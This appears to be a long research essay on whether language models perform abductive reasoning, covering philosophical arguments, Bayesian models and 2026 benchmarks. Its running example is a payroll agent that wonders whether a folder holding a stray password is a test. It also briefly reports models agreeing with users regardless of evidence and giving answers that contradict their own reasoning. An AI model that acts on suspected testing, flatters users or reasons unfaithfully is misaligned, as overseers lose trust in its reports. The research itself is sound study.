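In the model of Dasgupta and colleagues, the mind moves from its current hypothesis h to a neighboring one h′ with probability

min[1, P(E | h′) P(h′) / (P(E | h) P(h))].

The walk always accepts a proposed move to a better hypothesis and sometimes accepts a move to a worse one. It doesn't need the denominator of Bayes' theorem, which is a total over every possible hypothesis. In the folder example, unless something prompts another thought, the walk begins at a hypothesis drawn from the priors, so nine times in ten the first thought is a real firm with careless staff. A proposed move from there to "test" always succeeds, because 0.030 is greater than 0.018. A proposed move back succeeds 60% of the time. In the long run the walk spends 29% of its time on the careless firm, whereas someone who stops at the first thought will settle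 on it 90% of the time.

The starting point soon stops mattering when there are three hypotheses, but it can matter for a long while when there are many. Dasgupta and colleagues simulated a doctor diagnosing patients who could have any combination of eight diseases, which makes 256 hypotheses. The model estimated the probability that fever, nausea and fatigue came from a gastrointestinal disease. The estimate went up when they reworded the question as "food poisoning, stomach flu, or any other gastrointestinal disease", which means the same thing, because the new wording started the walk at good hypotheses that it might otherwise have missed. The estimate went down when the question instead mentioned gastroenteritis and stomach cancer, which fit those symptoms poorly, because a walk that starts at bad hypotheses easily moves to alternatives outside the category. Both effects faded as the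 number of samples grew into the thousands.

Psychologists had observed both effects in people, but in separate studies. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both with a single experimental design. People judged what other objects were likely to be in a scene, and the question mentioned either typical or unlikely examples. The researchers predicted that time pressure and mental distraction would strengthen the effects, but the results only partly supported this. The model also explains why earlier research found that people give less credence to hypotheses they thought of themselves than to the same hypotheses supplied by someone else. In the model, people who search for a hypothesis also think of competing ones, which makes the one they settle on seem less likely.

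This explains psychologically how van Fraassen's bad lot can arise. It also means that the question can bias the answer. Asking someone whether the folder is "a test, or something else" makes them start their search at "test".

### What a model would have to match

A language model may still be performing IBE if its confidence in a test differs from 0.48, since people don't meet that standard either. They favor single causes by a factor of about four, and they may misremember evidence against their choice. Some of their departures from Bayes' theorem may be useful. In experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to judge probabilities more accurately.

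People do respond to the evidence. In Lombrozo's second experiment, the share choosing the single disease fell from 94% to 39% as the odds moved from fifteen to one in its favor to ten to one against. A model that reasons at least as well as people should change its answers in a similar way when the numbers change and the story stays the same. A single diagnosis, right or wrong, cannot show whether a model does this.

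If a model made the same errors as people, this would not show why it made them. It could prefer single causes because it compares explanations much as people do, or because the people who wrote its training text preferred them. It could also have read about Treda. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would need to use new diseases and symptoms and vary the frequencies across many versions of the same case. The folder case can be tested the same way, by varying how many of the agent's jobs are tests. If the agent calls the folder a test as readily when tests make up one in ten thousand of its jobs as when they make up 5%, it has recognized a familiar kind of story and has not weighed the explanations.

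## The argument that models only imitate abduction

### Three accounts of one sentence

Suppose the payroll agent writes, "The placeholder name and the stray password suggest that this is a test." At least three processes could have produced that sentence.

The model may have *performed* abduction. In that case, because a test would explain the two oddities, it hypothesized that the folder is a test, and that hypothesis led it to write the sentence. If it also weighed the hypothesis against the rival explanations of carelessness, a tutorial and bait, it performed inference to the best explanation (IBE).

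The model may instead have *approximated* abduction, reaching much the same conclusions without considering any hypotheses. A hospital clerk with a good printed chart can look up fever, nausea and fatigue and read off a diagnosis. The clerk will be right about as often as the doctor who drew up the chart, without thinking about what any disease does to the body.

The model may instead be imitating the wording of abduction, having learned that phrases like "suggest that this is a test" tend to follow descriptions of placeholder names and stray passwords. If so, its explanations will be good only when the usual explanation happens to be right.

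An overseer has reason to care which of these happened. A model that performs abduction may think of an explanation of its situation that its overseer did not anticipate. A model that approximates abduction may fail without warning in cases its shortcut doesn't cover. If a model only imitates the wording of abduction, its remark about a test is weak evidence of what it will do with the password.

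Researchers often treat these claims as the same, partly because they disagree about what abduction is. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 60 papers, found that some researchers ask a model to choose from a list of explanations while others ask it to write one from scratch, and both groups call the task abduction. The survey also warns that higher accuracy does not necessarily show that a model is genuinely inferring explanations.

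An early study shows why. Pareschi (2023), in *Abductive Reasoning with the GPT-4 Language Model*, interviewed ChatGPT on three subjects and concluded that it was good at abduction. In the first interview, about a young man in an emergency room with spreading paralysis, the model proposed botulism or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Its diagnosis and treatment advice matched the doctors' decisions in the real case. In another, it reconstructed how investigators had solved a notorious Italian murder. In the last, it discussed the fate of the universe, and cosmologists judged its reasoning impeccable. But the model had probably read about the murder and the main theories of how the universe will end. The medical case is better evidence, though the model could have taken the same answer from a chart or a well-remembered textbook page. Pareschi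 called the work preliminary and wanted many more cases.

### A stochastic core and an abductive appearance

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that models only imitate abduction. The argument has four main premises.

1. Developers train a model to predict the next token, and the model writes by drawing tokens from the probabilities it has learned. The process is *stochastic*, meaning that it involves chance.
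2. The model has no explicit representation of truth or cause. It answers "Neil Armstrong" when someone asks who first walked on the Moon because those words most often come next.
3. The training text is full of abductions that people performed. Encyclopedia articles, forum answers and scientific papers set out evidence and then explain it, so a model that continues such text well will produce text of the same shape.
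4. The model cannot verify anything. It proposes explanations but has no way of its own to check them against the world.

They conclude that models produce explanations without any abductive reasoning.

They illustrate this with a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery, then thickened engine oil, and ends by saying that, based on the user's description, the battery is the most likely cause. They argue that the model has read many explanations of car trouble and has learned that people usually end by picking one cause. The example is well chosen because the user gave no description beyond the cold. A mechanic who was really comparing the two explanations would have asked whether the engine turned over at all.

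In the other main example, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor next to a spilt cup of coffee. The model suggests that Bob either slipped on the coffee and hit his head or fainted and dropped the cup. It favors slipping, "given that the coffee was spilt". This is poor reasoning, because a man who faints with a cup in his hand will spill it too, so the spill hardly supports one explanation over the other.

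However, Floridi and colleagues made up both answers as examples of what a model might write, so neither is evidence about models. The answers show what imitation would look like if it occurred. To find out whether it does, someone would have to change the details, for instance by leaving the cup upright and full on the counter, and see whether a real model still gave the coffee as the explanation.

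Floridi and colleagues also coin the term *over-abduction* for a model's habit of offering explanations when it has too little information. Where a person might say that more information is needed, the model guesses, sometimes inventing a medical syndrome or a study to support its guess. This habit is dangerous in an agent that has to decide whether a password is real, but it is weak evidence that models only imitate abduction. Musgrave and Lipton wanted reasoners to accept the best explanation only when it is good enough, and a person who accepts one that isn't is still reasoning, though badly.

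### What training to predict tokens settles

Developers train models to predict tokens, but many different computations could make those predictions. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the argument that a system cannot have a cognitive capacity because we can describe its operations as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. The argument works only if someone also shows that such a system cannot implement the capacity.

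Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the same complaint more bluntly in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defense of the view that models have minds. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that "next-token predictor" is itself a choice of description, since one could also describe the model at a lower level, as a number cruncher. Anyone who finds token prediction more informative has already accepted a reason to prefer a higher-level description, and the same reason may favor moving to a still higher level.

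Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that some tokens are hard to predict without reasoning. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a network has to solve a small logic problem or recall an existing solution. They also object that token prediction explains too much, because it accounts equally well for the agent calling the folder a test or a real firm. The hypothesis that the model weighs explanations is riskier and more informative, because it implies that the answer should change when the evidence does.

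These arguments defeat the inference from training to mere imitation. They do not show that any model has learned to abduce.

The part of the premise that says models are stochastic supports the conclusion even less. Floridi and colleagues themselves observe that whether a process counts as stochastic depends on how we describe it. If Jones wears a suit exactly when a morning coin toss comes up heads, Jones's clothes look random only to people who can't see the coin. They also grant that a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that links diseases to symptoms, can find the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms, "effectively performing IBE". So an entirely statistical process can do what IBE does. If Dasgupta and colleagues are right, people also come up with hypotheses by random sampling.

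Floridi and colleagues could fairly insist that the Bayesian network contains a variable for each disease, which somebody put there, while a language model's inputs and outputs are only tokens. Finding out whether a language model has developed anything inside that plays the role of such a variable requires examining its activations, because knowing its training objective isn't enough. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) is more deflationary. It describes a language model as an implicit Markov kernel, roughly a rule that assigns probabilities to what comes next given what is there now, and proposes to drop the vague word "reasoning" and measure how well the model infers under uncertainty. That is sensible advice, but it leaves out whether the model considered a particular hypothesis about its situation, which may be what an overseer most wants to know.

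### Truth, cause and familiar templates

Floridi and colleagues consider the objection that human abduction relies on knowledge of causes, which models lack. They reply that a model has a vast store of commonsense causal knowledge, learned from countless sentences about slippery floors and missed meals. They say that a model asked for a possible cause of smoke will answer "fire" in a causal sense, and not merely because the two words occur together. But it has no bodily experience of pushing a cup off a table.

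This reply gives up much of the premise that models don't represent causes. Abduction needs some information about what would lead to what, but the reasoner needn't get it through its own senses. A detective can solve a case from the file without examining the evidence in person. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein likewise reject the argument that a model trained only to predict words cannot represent the world.

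The premise that the training text records human abduction is true, and it explains why models write explanations so fluently. But it doesn't show that models have learned only to write fluently, since people also learn to explain things partly by reading explanations. As evidence that models have learned only the templates, Floridi and colleagues use puzzles. Critics point out that models beat people on some reasoning tests. Floridi and colleagues reply that a model may have seen many worked examples, like a student who can solve any problem in a familiar format. If the format changes, the model may fail where a person would adapt.

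Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "I can't operate". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave that answer when users rewrote the riddle to say that the mother had died, or to stress that the surgeon was a man. This looks a lot like imitation of wording. But people make a similar mistake when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah took them. Such errors show that a model or person relied on a template on that occasion, but not that they have no other way to answer.

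Cappelen and Dever have a better case for separating the two. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must ferry a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a small boat. When the boat was large enough for everything, ChatGPT still gave a complicated series of crossings. When told to read carefully and not assume the puzzle was familiar, it put everything in the boat. The instruction contained no hint of the solution, so the model must already have been able to find it. This should not reassure an overseer much, because an agent that can read carefully but doesn't may still misjudge the folder.

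### Verification and weak abduction

In Peirce's account, abduction ends with suspecting that a hypothesis is true, and testing comes afterward. A reasoner who proposes that the folder is a test but never checks the change history has still performed abduction, though it has neglected the rest of the inquiry. So even if a model could not verify its hypotheses, that would not prevent it from performing abduction. It also would not prevent IBE, which only requires the model to choose among hypotheses using the evidence it already has.

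Floridi and colleagues deny in their abstract that models do any abductive reasoning, but elsewhere they come close to accepting that models do. They describe inquiry as having two parts: abduction provides a candidate explanation, and statistical testing then assesses it. They write that models "seem to perform only the first part". They also write that models "seem to perform at least weak abduction", which they explain as constructing a plausible story from the facts, and sometimes even strong abduction, when a test supplies the candidate explanations.

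The word "seem" keeps these statements from contradicting each other. Floridi and colleagues respond to the objection that comparing models to reasoners is misguided by saying that they mean only an analogy between a model's output and that of someone who abduces. But by their own definition, anything that constructs a plausible story from the facts performs weak abduction. To deny that models do this, they have to add a condition, for example that the reasoner must understand the story or hold the hypothesis in mind. Such a condition may be reasonable, but they would then need evidence that models fail to meet it, and a description of token prediction isn't that evidence.

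Their remaining replies make it hard to see what such evidence could be. They answer the objection that models' explanations are often incoherent by saying that newer models write much better ones, because they capture more of the regularities in human language. They also say that if a future model incorporated an "abduction engine", that would confirm that ordinary models lacked one. This approach attributes failures to imitation, successes to better imitation, and a decisive success to an added component. The hypothesis that models only imitate should yield predictions of its own.

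### A better skeptical argument

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) suspect that if models think at all, they think only by association, as when the word "Paris" brings France to mind. Associations don't respond to reasons. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, will feel sick at the smell of it even after learning that poison was to blame. The association weakens only through *extinction*, which means smelling the dish repeatedly without getting sick, or *counterconditioning*, which means pairing the smell with something pleasant. This gives skeptics a testable criterion, that a step from one thought to another is probably associative if only extinction or counterconditioning can change it.

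The argument also covers ways of changing a model's behavior. Further training on text works like extinction: a model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop following "sleep" with "furiously" once it has been trained on Wikipedia. Training with human ratings works like counterconditioning, because a low score discourages a response. Raising the temperature makes the choice of tokens more random, but doesn't act on any particular step.

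Gottlieb and colleagues admit that conversation, in which a user seems to give the model reasons, is the hard case. A model shown that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 will work out that 4 goes with 9, which they grant doesn't look much like associative learning. But a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. If its beliefs are stored in those weights, it can't come to believe what the user tells it, and so can't act on it as a reason, because acting for a reason requires believing it.

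This step of the argument needs more support. Gottlieb and colleagues start by counting both standing beliefs and passing judgments as thoughts. The agent's view that *this* folder is a test would be a passing judgment, and it could exist in the activations without any change to the weights. A person with severe amnesia can still reason about the folder today, even if they will have forgotten it by tomorrow. Gottlieb and colleagues also describe the philosopher Cameron Buckner's theory that inference is itself a refined kind of association. Buckner's example is a group of lions that have learned to attack giraffes, which are normally too dangerous, when a sandy riverbed traps the giraffes' legs. If that counts as inference, a purely associative mind could infer too.

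Their criterion still holds despite these objections. Whatever we call the process, an agent that drops the test hypothesis for a good reason but not for a bad one differs from an agent whose conclusion only retraining can change.

### What the discoveries of 2026 show

Floridi and colleagues allow that a model can recombine its training data creatively, but they expect its imitation of reasoning to fail in truly novel situations and on complex logical puzzles. Their claim that a model "proves nothing" is now out of date.

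3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the worst-case running time must grow exponentially (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the core of the algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and a computer can check the version of the proof written in the language Lean 4.

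The model can't have been repeating the usual answer, which was that no such algorithm existed. It surely recombined known material, as a skeptic may say. The 92 works in the paper's bibliography include several on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, and standard papers on satisfiability. By Peirce's standard, recombining known material doesn't count against the algorithm's novelty.

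Another case concerns verification. Anthropic says a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, separate sessions of the model that each took on part of the job, and found a new lower bound. According to Anthropic, the subagents then reviewed the proofs, searched for counterexamples, checked 54 papers to see whether the result was already known, and proved it again from scratch. Claude also recommended that a human number theorist check it.

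Floridi and colleagues exclude models that get help from other systems, and these subagents did write hundreds of Python scripts. But the reviewers of the proofs were also Claude, and using scripts doesn't show that the subagents can't infer explanations, just as sending blood to a laboratory doesn't show that a doctor can't diagnose.

Still, finding a proof differs from explaining an observation. A proof shows that its conclusion must be true, and a computer can confirm every step, but no program can confirm that the password was in the folder because someone was careless. Two different proofs of a theorem can both be correct, whereas "it's a test" and "it's a real firm" are competing explanations, and choosing between them requires a sense of how common tests are. Developers can also reward correct proofs automatically, so models could become very good at proving things without getting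 much better at judging explanations. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally did worse on abductive tasks than on deductive ones.

The discoveries count against imitation as a general account of what models do. A system that tries 650 ideas, drops them all and later finds one that works is generating candidates and rejecting bad ones, which is a large part of what Peirce meant by inquiry. The discoveries are much weaker evidence that the same system will choose well among explanations of a stray password, because there it gets no feedback when it chooses wrongly.

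### Four tests

Better evidence would come from experiments on which the three claims make different predictions, and the Example Corp folder can supply them.

One way to test whether a model only imitates abduction is to give it evidence that requires a new hypothesis. An experimenter could invent a payroll program and write a manual for it, with a remark deep in the text that the program saves the administrator's password to a text file whenever an export stops halfway. The agent would receive the manual, the folder containing the password file and the broken export script, but no list of possible explanations. A model that only imitates wording should blame a careless engineer or say that the situation is a test, because those explanations are familiar. A model that performs or approximates abduction should infer that the program saved the password when the export failed. One success could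 be luck, so the experimenter would need to repeat the test with many invented mechanisms.

*Choices that follow the probabilities.* With the invented numbers used earlier, the probability of a test should fall from 48% to about 0.2% if only one job in ten thousand is a test and real firms make up the difference. The experimenter can also keep the original priors and change a likelihood. If the agent learns that this client's staff are sloppy, so that a real folder would contain both oddities 20% of the time instead of 2%, the probability of a test should fall from 48% to about 13%. Even if the model's answers don't match these figures, they should move in the right direction, and by more when the numbers change more.

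*Revision on contrary evidence.* After calling the folder a test, the agent finds eleven years of edits in it. Suppose 50% of real firms' folders have such a history, compared with 5% of tutorial folders and 1% of test folders. The probability that the folder is a test then drops from 48% to 3%, and the probability that it belongs to a real firm rises to 90%. In a matching trial, the user only says, "I don't think it's a test." Floridi and colleagues note that models tend to agree with their users. A model that changes its answer as readily for the remark as for the edits is agreeing with the user without weighing the evidence.

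*An internal hypothesis that causes the answer.* The clerk could pass all the tests so far with a large enough chart, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell whether it performs abduction or only approximates it. They would find the activations that correspond to "this is a test", alter them while the folder stays the same, and see whether the agent's conclusion changes. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that an electrode that made you think of food whenever you did sums would reveal nothing about how you normally do sums, so a change in one answer is not enough evidence. An agent that has concluded that the folder is a test should also expect to find a script that records its actions, doubt that anyone's wages depend on the export, and be more surprised by eleven years of edits. If altering one internal state shifts all of these expectations together, the model is using the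 hypothesis as an explanation, unlike the clerk with the chart.

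## How well models generate, choose and revise explanations

Many studies of abduction in language models use ART, a collection of very short stories with the middle missing. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gives the example of a story that begins "Alec works at the renaissance fair" and ends "They had to make it seem like part of the act." In one form of the task, which tests hypothesis selection, the model chooses between two explanations of the ending: Alec jumped up in front of everyone, or Alec's phone started ringing during a performance. The official answer is the phone, because it is out of place at a renaissance fair and so needs explaining away. In the other form, which tests hypothesis generation, the model sees only the beginning and the end and writes the middle itself.

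Bhagavatula and colleagues built ART, published in 2020, from the beginnings and endings of existing stories. They asked people to write a middle that explained the change between them, and asked other people to alter each middle slightly so that it no longer worked. They then used BERT, an early language model, to pick out the pairs of middles that were hardest to tell apart.

Arthur gave 160 of these items to 120 American adults, 40 items each, and asked them to answer as fast as they could without losing accuracy. They chose the official answer 78.8% of the time. Models tended to miss the same items as people. People scored 82.5% on the items that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Arthur argues that a model which had memorized the answers would score close to 100%, so the shared errors suggest that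 models reason about the stories. Another possible explanation is that some of the official answers are poor. If half the readers reject an official answer, a model that also rejects it may not have made a mistake.

Models also wrote longer chains of thought for the items that took people longer, even after Arthur controlled for the length of the text. The correlation was 0.55 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, the only model in the study not trained for reasoning. Arthur thinks this is better evidence of real search than a similar result for deduction would be. A model could learn which forms of syllogism are hard and write more about those, but the difficulty of an ART item can't be told from its form. Ambiguity might still explain some of the correlation, since a story with two decent explanations would slow people down and give a model more to write about.

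### With and without a list of candidates

A list of candidate explanations makes diagnosis much easier. In their survey, Salimi and colleagues also tested eleven models on patient cases from a medical dataset called DDXPlus. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked diagnoses from a supplied list, the right one was in its top three 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.0% when it had to propose the diagnoses itself. The list includes diseases the model might not have thought of, which keeps it from choosing the best of several wrong diagnoses.

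Some of the same researchers later built a much larger collection of tests, *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026). They ran eight models from the GPT, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen families on 27 datasets, with 50 cases from each. The cases included everyday stories, medical diagnosis, faults in computer systems and hypotheses in materials science. On ART, the models averaged 84.5% accuracy when they chose an explanation and 38.2% when they wrote one. On e-CARE, a set of questions about everyday causes, the averages were 82.8% and 47.5%.

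| Test | Study | Choosing | Writing | What counted as success in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-5.4 | Survey | 98.7% | 63.0% | The right disease in the top three |
| ART, average of models | *AbductionBench* | 84.5% | 38.2% | Same explanation as the reference answer |
| e-CARE, average of models | *AbductionBench* | 82.8% | 47.5% | Same explanation as the reference answer |
| ART, GPT-5.4 | Survey | 87.2% | 71.3% | Judged better than a human's explanation |

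The drop on ART is partly due to a difference in scoring between the two forms of the task. Guessing between two options gives the right answer half the time, but guessing a missing event almost never does. A model that could identify the right answer for 69% of the pairs and guessed at random on the rest would score about 84.5%, so 69% is a fairer figure to compare with 38.2%.

How written answers are graded matters even more. In *AbductionBench*, another language model compares each written explanation with a single reference answer and scores it 1 or 0. It is told to give 0 to any explanation that names a different cause. Suppose a model writes that Alec's costume split down the back in the middle of a sword fight. That explains why they had to make something seem like part of the act at least as well as the reference answer, a ringing phone, but it would score 0. The survey's head-to-head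 comparisons also suggest that the 38.2% figure understates models' ability, since GPT-5.4's explanations beat the human-written ones 71.3% of the time.

Even the ranking of models depends on the measure. In the survey, GPT-4o's explanations on ART scored highest on all three measures of textual similarity to the reference answers, but Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4 won more of the head-to-head comparisons. The accuracy of the grader in *AbductionBench* is also uncertain, because the benchmark's builders read samples of its verdicts and revised its instructions but did not systematically measure how often it was right.

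The drop in diagnostic performance is better evidence that generation is a weakness, because a patient's recorded disease is a much more definite answer than the missing middle of a story. The survey calls diagnosis the clearest case of the gap and says the results on ART and e-CARE are harder to interpret. The diagnosis task is also closer to the payroll agent's position, because the agent isn't given a list of explanations that includes "a security team planted this password as bait".

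Researchers can score explanations for their virtues instead of comparing them with a single reference answer. Dalal and colleagues tried this in 2024 with IBE-Eval, which, according to *AbductionBench*, rates an explanation for consistency, parsimony, coherence and how uncertain its wording is. Arthur reports that criteria of this kind improved automatic grading of everyday explanations. But parsimony and coherence are close to what Lipton called loveliness, so a method like this can reward a lovely explanation that is false.

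### When no candidate is good enough

Multiple-choice tests usually include a good explanation among the options, but half of the 216 problems in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* don't. Each problem gives a rule and an observation and offers three answers: a hypothesis, its negation, or "Neither is a good explanation." "Neither" is correct when, for example, the rule is that everything made in a certain restaurant is spicy and the observation is that these cakes were made there. It follows that the cakes are spicy, but that doesn't explain why they were made there.

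Without worked examples, GPT-4 answered none of the 108 problems correctly where neither option explained the observation. When one of the options did explain it, GPT-4 chose correctly more than 80% of the time. Its overall score was 41.7%, compared with 72.2% on matching deduction problems. Worked examples raised Llama 3 70B's score on the "neither" problems to 63%, but raised GPT-4's to only 3%.

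The researchers posted this study in March 2026, but they tested much older models and limited answers to ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. Newer models with more room may do far better. GPT-4's error is still a clear example of what Floridi and colleagues call over-abduction, and a test that always includes a right answer would not have revealed it.

*AbductionBench* includes a milder version of this problem. Every model lost accuracy when it could select more than one explanation, with a loss of about 4 points for Qwen-3.5-27B and 28 points for the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B. A model that may select several explanations has to decide whether each is good enough, rather than only which is best. Part of the loss comes from the scoring, though, because an answer counted only if the whole selection was correct.

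### Finding more than one explanation

The overseer of a payroll agent would like it to think of several explanations of the folder before settling on one. He, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *GEAR* that tests of abduction should score a set of hypotheses. Their framework checks whether each hypothesis fits the observations, how many new cases it makes predictions about, and how much the hypotheses disagree with one another.

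Suppose a machine turns 1, 10 and 100 all into 1. It might reverse the digits, divide the number by itself, or always answer 1. Trying 12 would rule out at least one of these rules, because reversing the digits gives 21 and the other two give 1. In a study by He and colleagues, nine models, including OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, were given 1,500 puzzles of roughly this kind. The researchers kept asking for new hypotheses until a model had produced three bad ones. Only 35% of the 50,340 hypotheses fit the observations they were supposed to explain.

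He and colleagues also estimate that ordinary grading marks about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong. In these puzzles, the usual test is whether a hypothesis predicts cases that the model hasn't seen. A hypothesis that fails this test is false, but the model may still have reasoned well from the cases it had. For Peirce, abduction produces a suspicion worth testing, and by that standard many of the rejected hypotheses were successes.

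In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) used puzzles for which a computer can list every hypothesis that fits the evidence. In one type, the model sees a pile of blocks from above and has to work out how it might look from the side. If three squares hold blocks and each stack can be up to five blocks high, 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 arrangements fit the view. Chen and colleagues measured the share of a model's proposals that fit (validity), the share that did not repeat an earlier proposal (uniqueness), and the share of all fitting hypotheses that the model found (recovery).

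When there were few valid hypotheses, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 found nearly all of them. On block puzzles with 125 solutions, they found only 75%, 65% and 79% of the solutions, and on a puzzle about cause and effect with 160 solutions, they found 71%, 72% and 58%. Every solution they proposed on these puzzles fit, so a test that checked only correctness would have given all three models full marks.

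Chen and colleagues explain the shortfall with a formula. If a model draws N hypotheses independently from M that fit, and proposes hypothesis h with probability p(h), then the share it should expect to recover is

(1/M) Σₕ [1 − (1 − p(h))ᴺ].

The expression inside the brackets is the probability that h appears at least once. A hypothesis that the model proposes one time in a million will almost certainly not appear in a few hundred draws. A model that strongly favors a few hypotheses can therefore be right every time and still miss most of the others.

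The formula also shows that a model can miss some hypotheses even if it is equally likely to generate each one. Such a model would recover only about 63% of 125 solutions in 125 independent draws, because it would often repeat solutions by chance. By that standard 75% is respectable. It is less impressive if the model could see its earlier proposals, and Chen and colleagues describe their procedure both as independent draws and as proposals made with the history in view.

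In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave three models three times as many draws on a set of logic puzzles. That should raise recovery from 63% to about 95% for a generator that is equally likely to produce each hypothesis. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 hardly changed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's recovery fell by 10 points. On the same type of puzzle, none of seven models found a fitting formula with more than three logical operators, although GPT-5 found 61% of the simpler ones. When the researchers asked for formulas of each length in turn, Grok 4 found 17% of the long ones, so it could produce complicated hypotheses but hadn't done so until asked.

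Lombrozo found the same preference in people who diagnosed aliens, but here it affects which hypotheses a model generates at all. For the payroll folder, a model with this preference would readily propose "it's a test" or "somebody was careless". It might never propose that the firm is real, its staff copied the configuration from a tutorial, and its security team later planted the password.

There may also be a trade-off between novelty and correctness. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) describes work in which Qi and colleagues showed models examples of biomedical findings paired with the hypotheses that explained them. More examples made the models' own hypotheses more often correct but less novel.

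### Whether written reasoning helps

*AbductionBench* ran most tasks twice, once with a direct answer and once with a chain of thought first. Written reasoning helped when the explanation depended on linking several facts. In ProofWriter, for example, a model has to find the missing fact that would make a conclusion follow from given rules. Written reasoning raised the score of Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, from 15% to 53%. But it often hurt when the task was to propose an explanation freely. It lowered the score of GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, from 77% to 65% on proposing mechanisms in materials science. Some of the largest gains came from small Qwen models that often failed to finish their reasoning in the required format. Those gains are less certain because the scores count only finished answers.

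Longer reasoning was associated with worse answers. On short cases, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 79% of the time when it reasoned in two steps and 53% when it took eight. The extra steps may not have caused the errors, since a model probably takes more steps when a case is hard.

The researchers also had a language model examine the chains of thought. Correct and incorrect chains were almost equally likely to argue from evidence to hypothesis. They differed more in how they used the evidence. Correct chains used 72% of the observations, while incorrect ones used 61%, and correct chains also compared the candidates more thoroughly. Incorrect chains were more likely to contain unresolved contradictions, which tended to appear in the first few steps.

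That finding is relevant to training models in abduction. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for reaching the correct explanation, covering the evidence and arguing from evidence to explanation. If correct and incorrect chains of reasoning hardly differ in direction, the third reward may mostly teach a model to put the evidence before the explanation. The rewards for correctness and coverage look more useful.

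Sometimes a model's answer didn't match its reasoning. In a puzzle about a murder in a department store, GPT-5.6-Luna worked through the timeline and called Justin Tanner, the murderer, "a likely suspect", but then accused Ed Puckett. In another murder puzzle, Gemini-3.8-Flash ended its reasoning by considering whether Homer, a janitor, had the opportunity to kill the victim, but then correctly named the other suspect, Clara. In both cases, an overseer who read only the reasoning would have predicted the model's answer incorrectly.

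A system can also score well on short stories without writing an explanation. The researchers tested Jev, a commercial system that picks an option and gives probabilities but writes no text. It scored 86.7% on ART, higher than all four smaller language models when they also answered directly. On True Detective, a set of long mystery stories, it scored only 36%, about half as much as the best language model. Long stories with scattered clues are therefore a better test of whether a system can weigh explanations against a body of evidence.

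### Sticking with the first explanation

One of the True Detective stories concerns a stolen book. In one attempt, GPT-5.6-Luna immediately concluded that a character called Rusty was guilty because the thief had left a note in chapter 16, a chapter that mattered to Rusty. It then interpreted all the later clues on that assumption. In another attempt, it based its answer on who had controlled the hiding place and correctly named Uncle Ezra.

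Settling on an answer early isn't always a mistake. GPT-5.6-Luna solved a different mystery twice, once naming the thief in its first sentence and once only at the end. Across the three models the researchers compared most closely, correct and incorrect chains of thought first mentioned their eventual answer at the same point on average, about halfway through. The danger is that a model will keep an early answer when later evidence counts against it, and a task that supplies all the evidence at once doesn't test this well.

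*AbductionBench* has one task in which the evidence arrives in stages. The model has to identify the group behind a series of cyberattacks from 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, given over four to six turns. The evidence includes the group's profile, motives and techniques, as well as documented incidents. The model names a group after every turn and can still see all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers. The researchers ran 50 cases with each of the eight models, for a total of 400 episodes.

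In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same group at every turn. Keeping an answer makes sense when it is right, but the final scores imply that the first answer was wrong in 326 episodes. The models corrected only 7 of these wrong answers, about 2%, and changed a right first answer to a wrong final one in 2 episodes. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer more often, in 48% of its episodes, but never named the right group.

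Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence, but there are other possible explanations for the result. A model that knows little about a group can't name it, however much evidence it sees. The first few items may be the most informative, in which case the later ones give the model little reason to change its answer. The model can also see its earlier answers and may repeat them to stay consistent, which would be a milder problem that a fresh session could fix.

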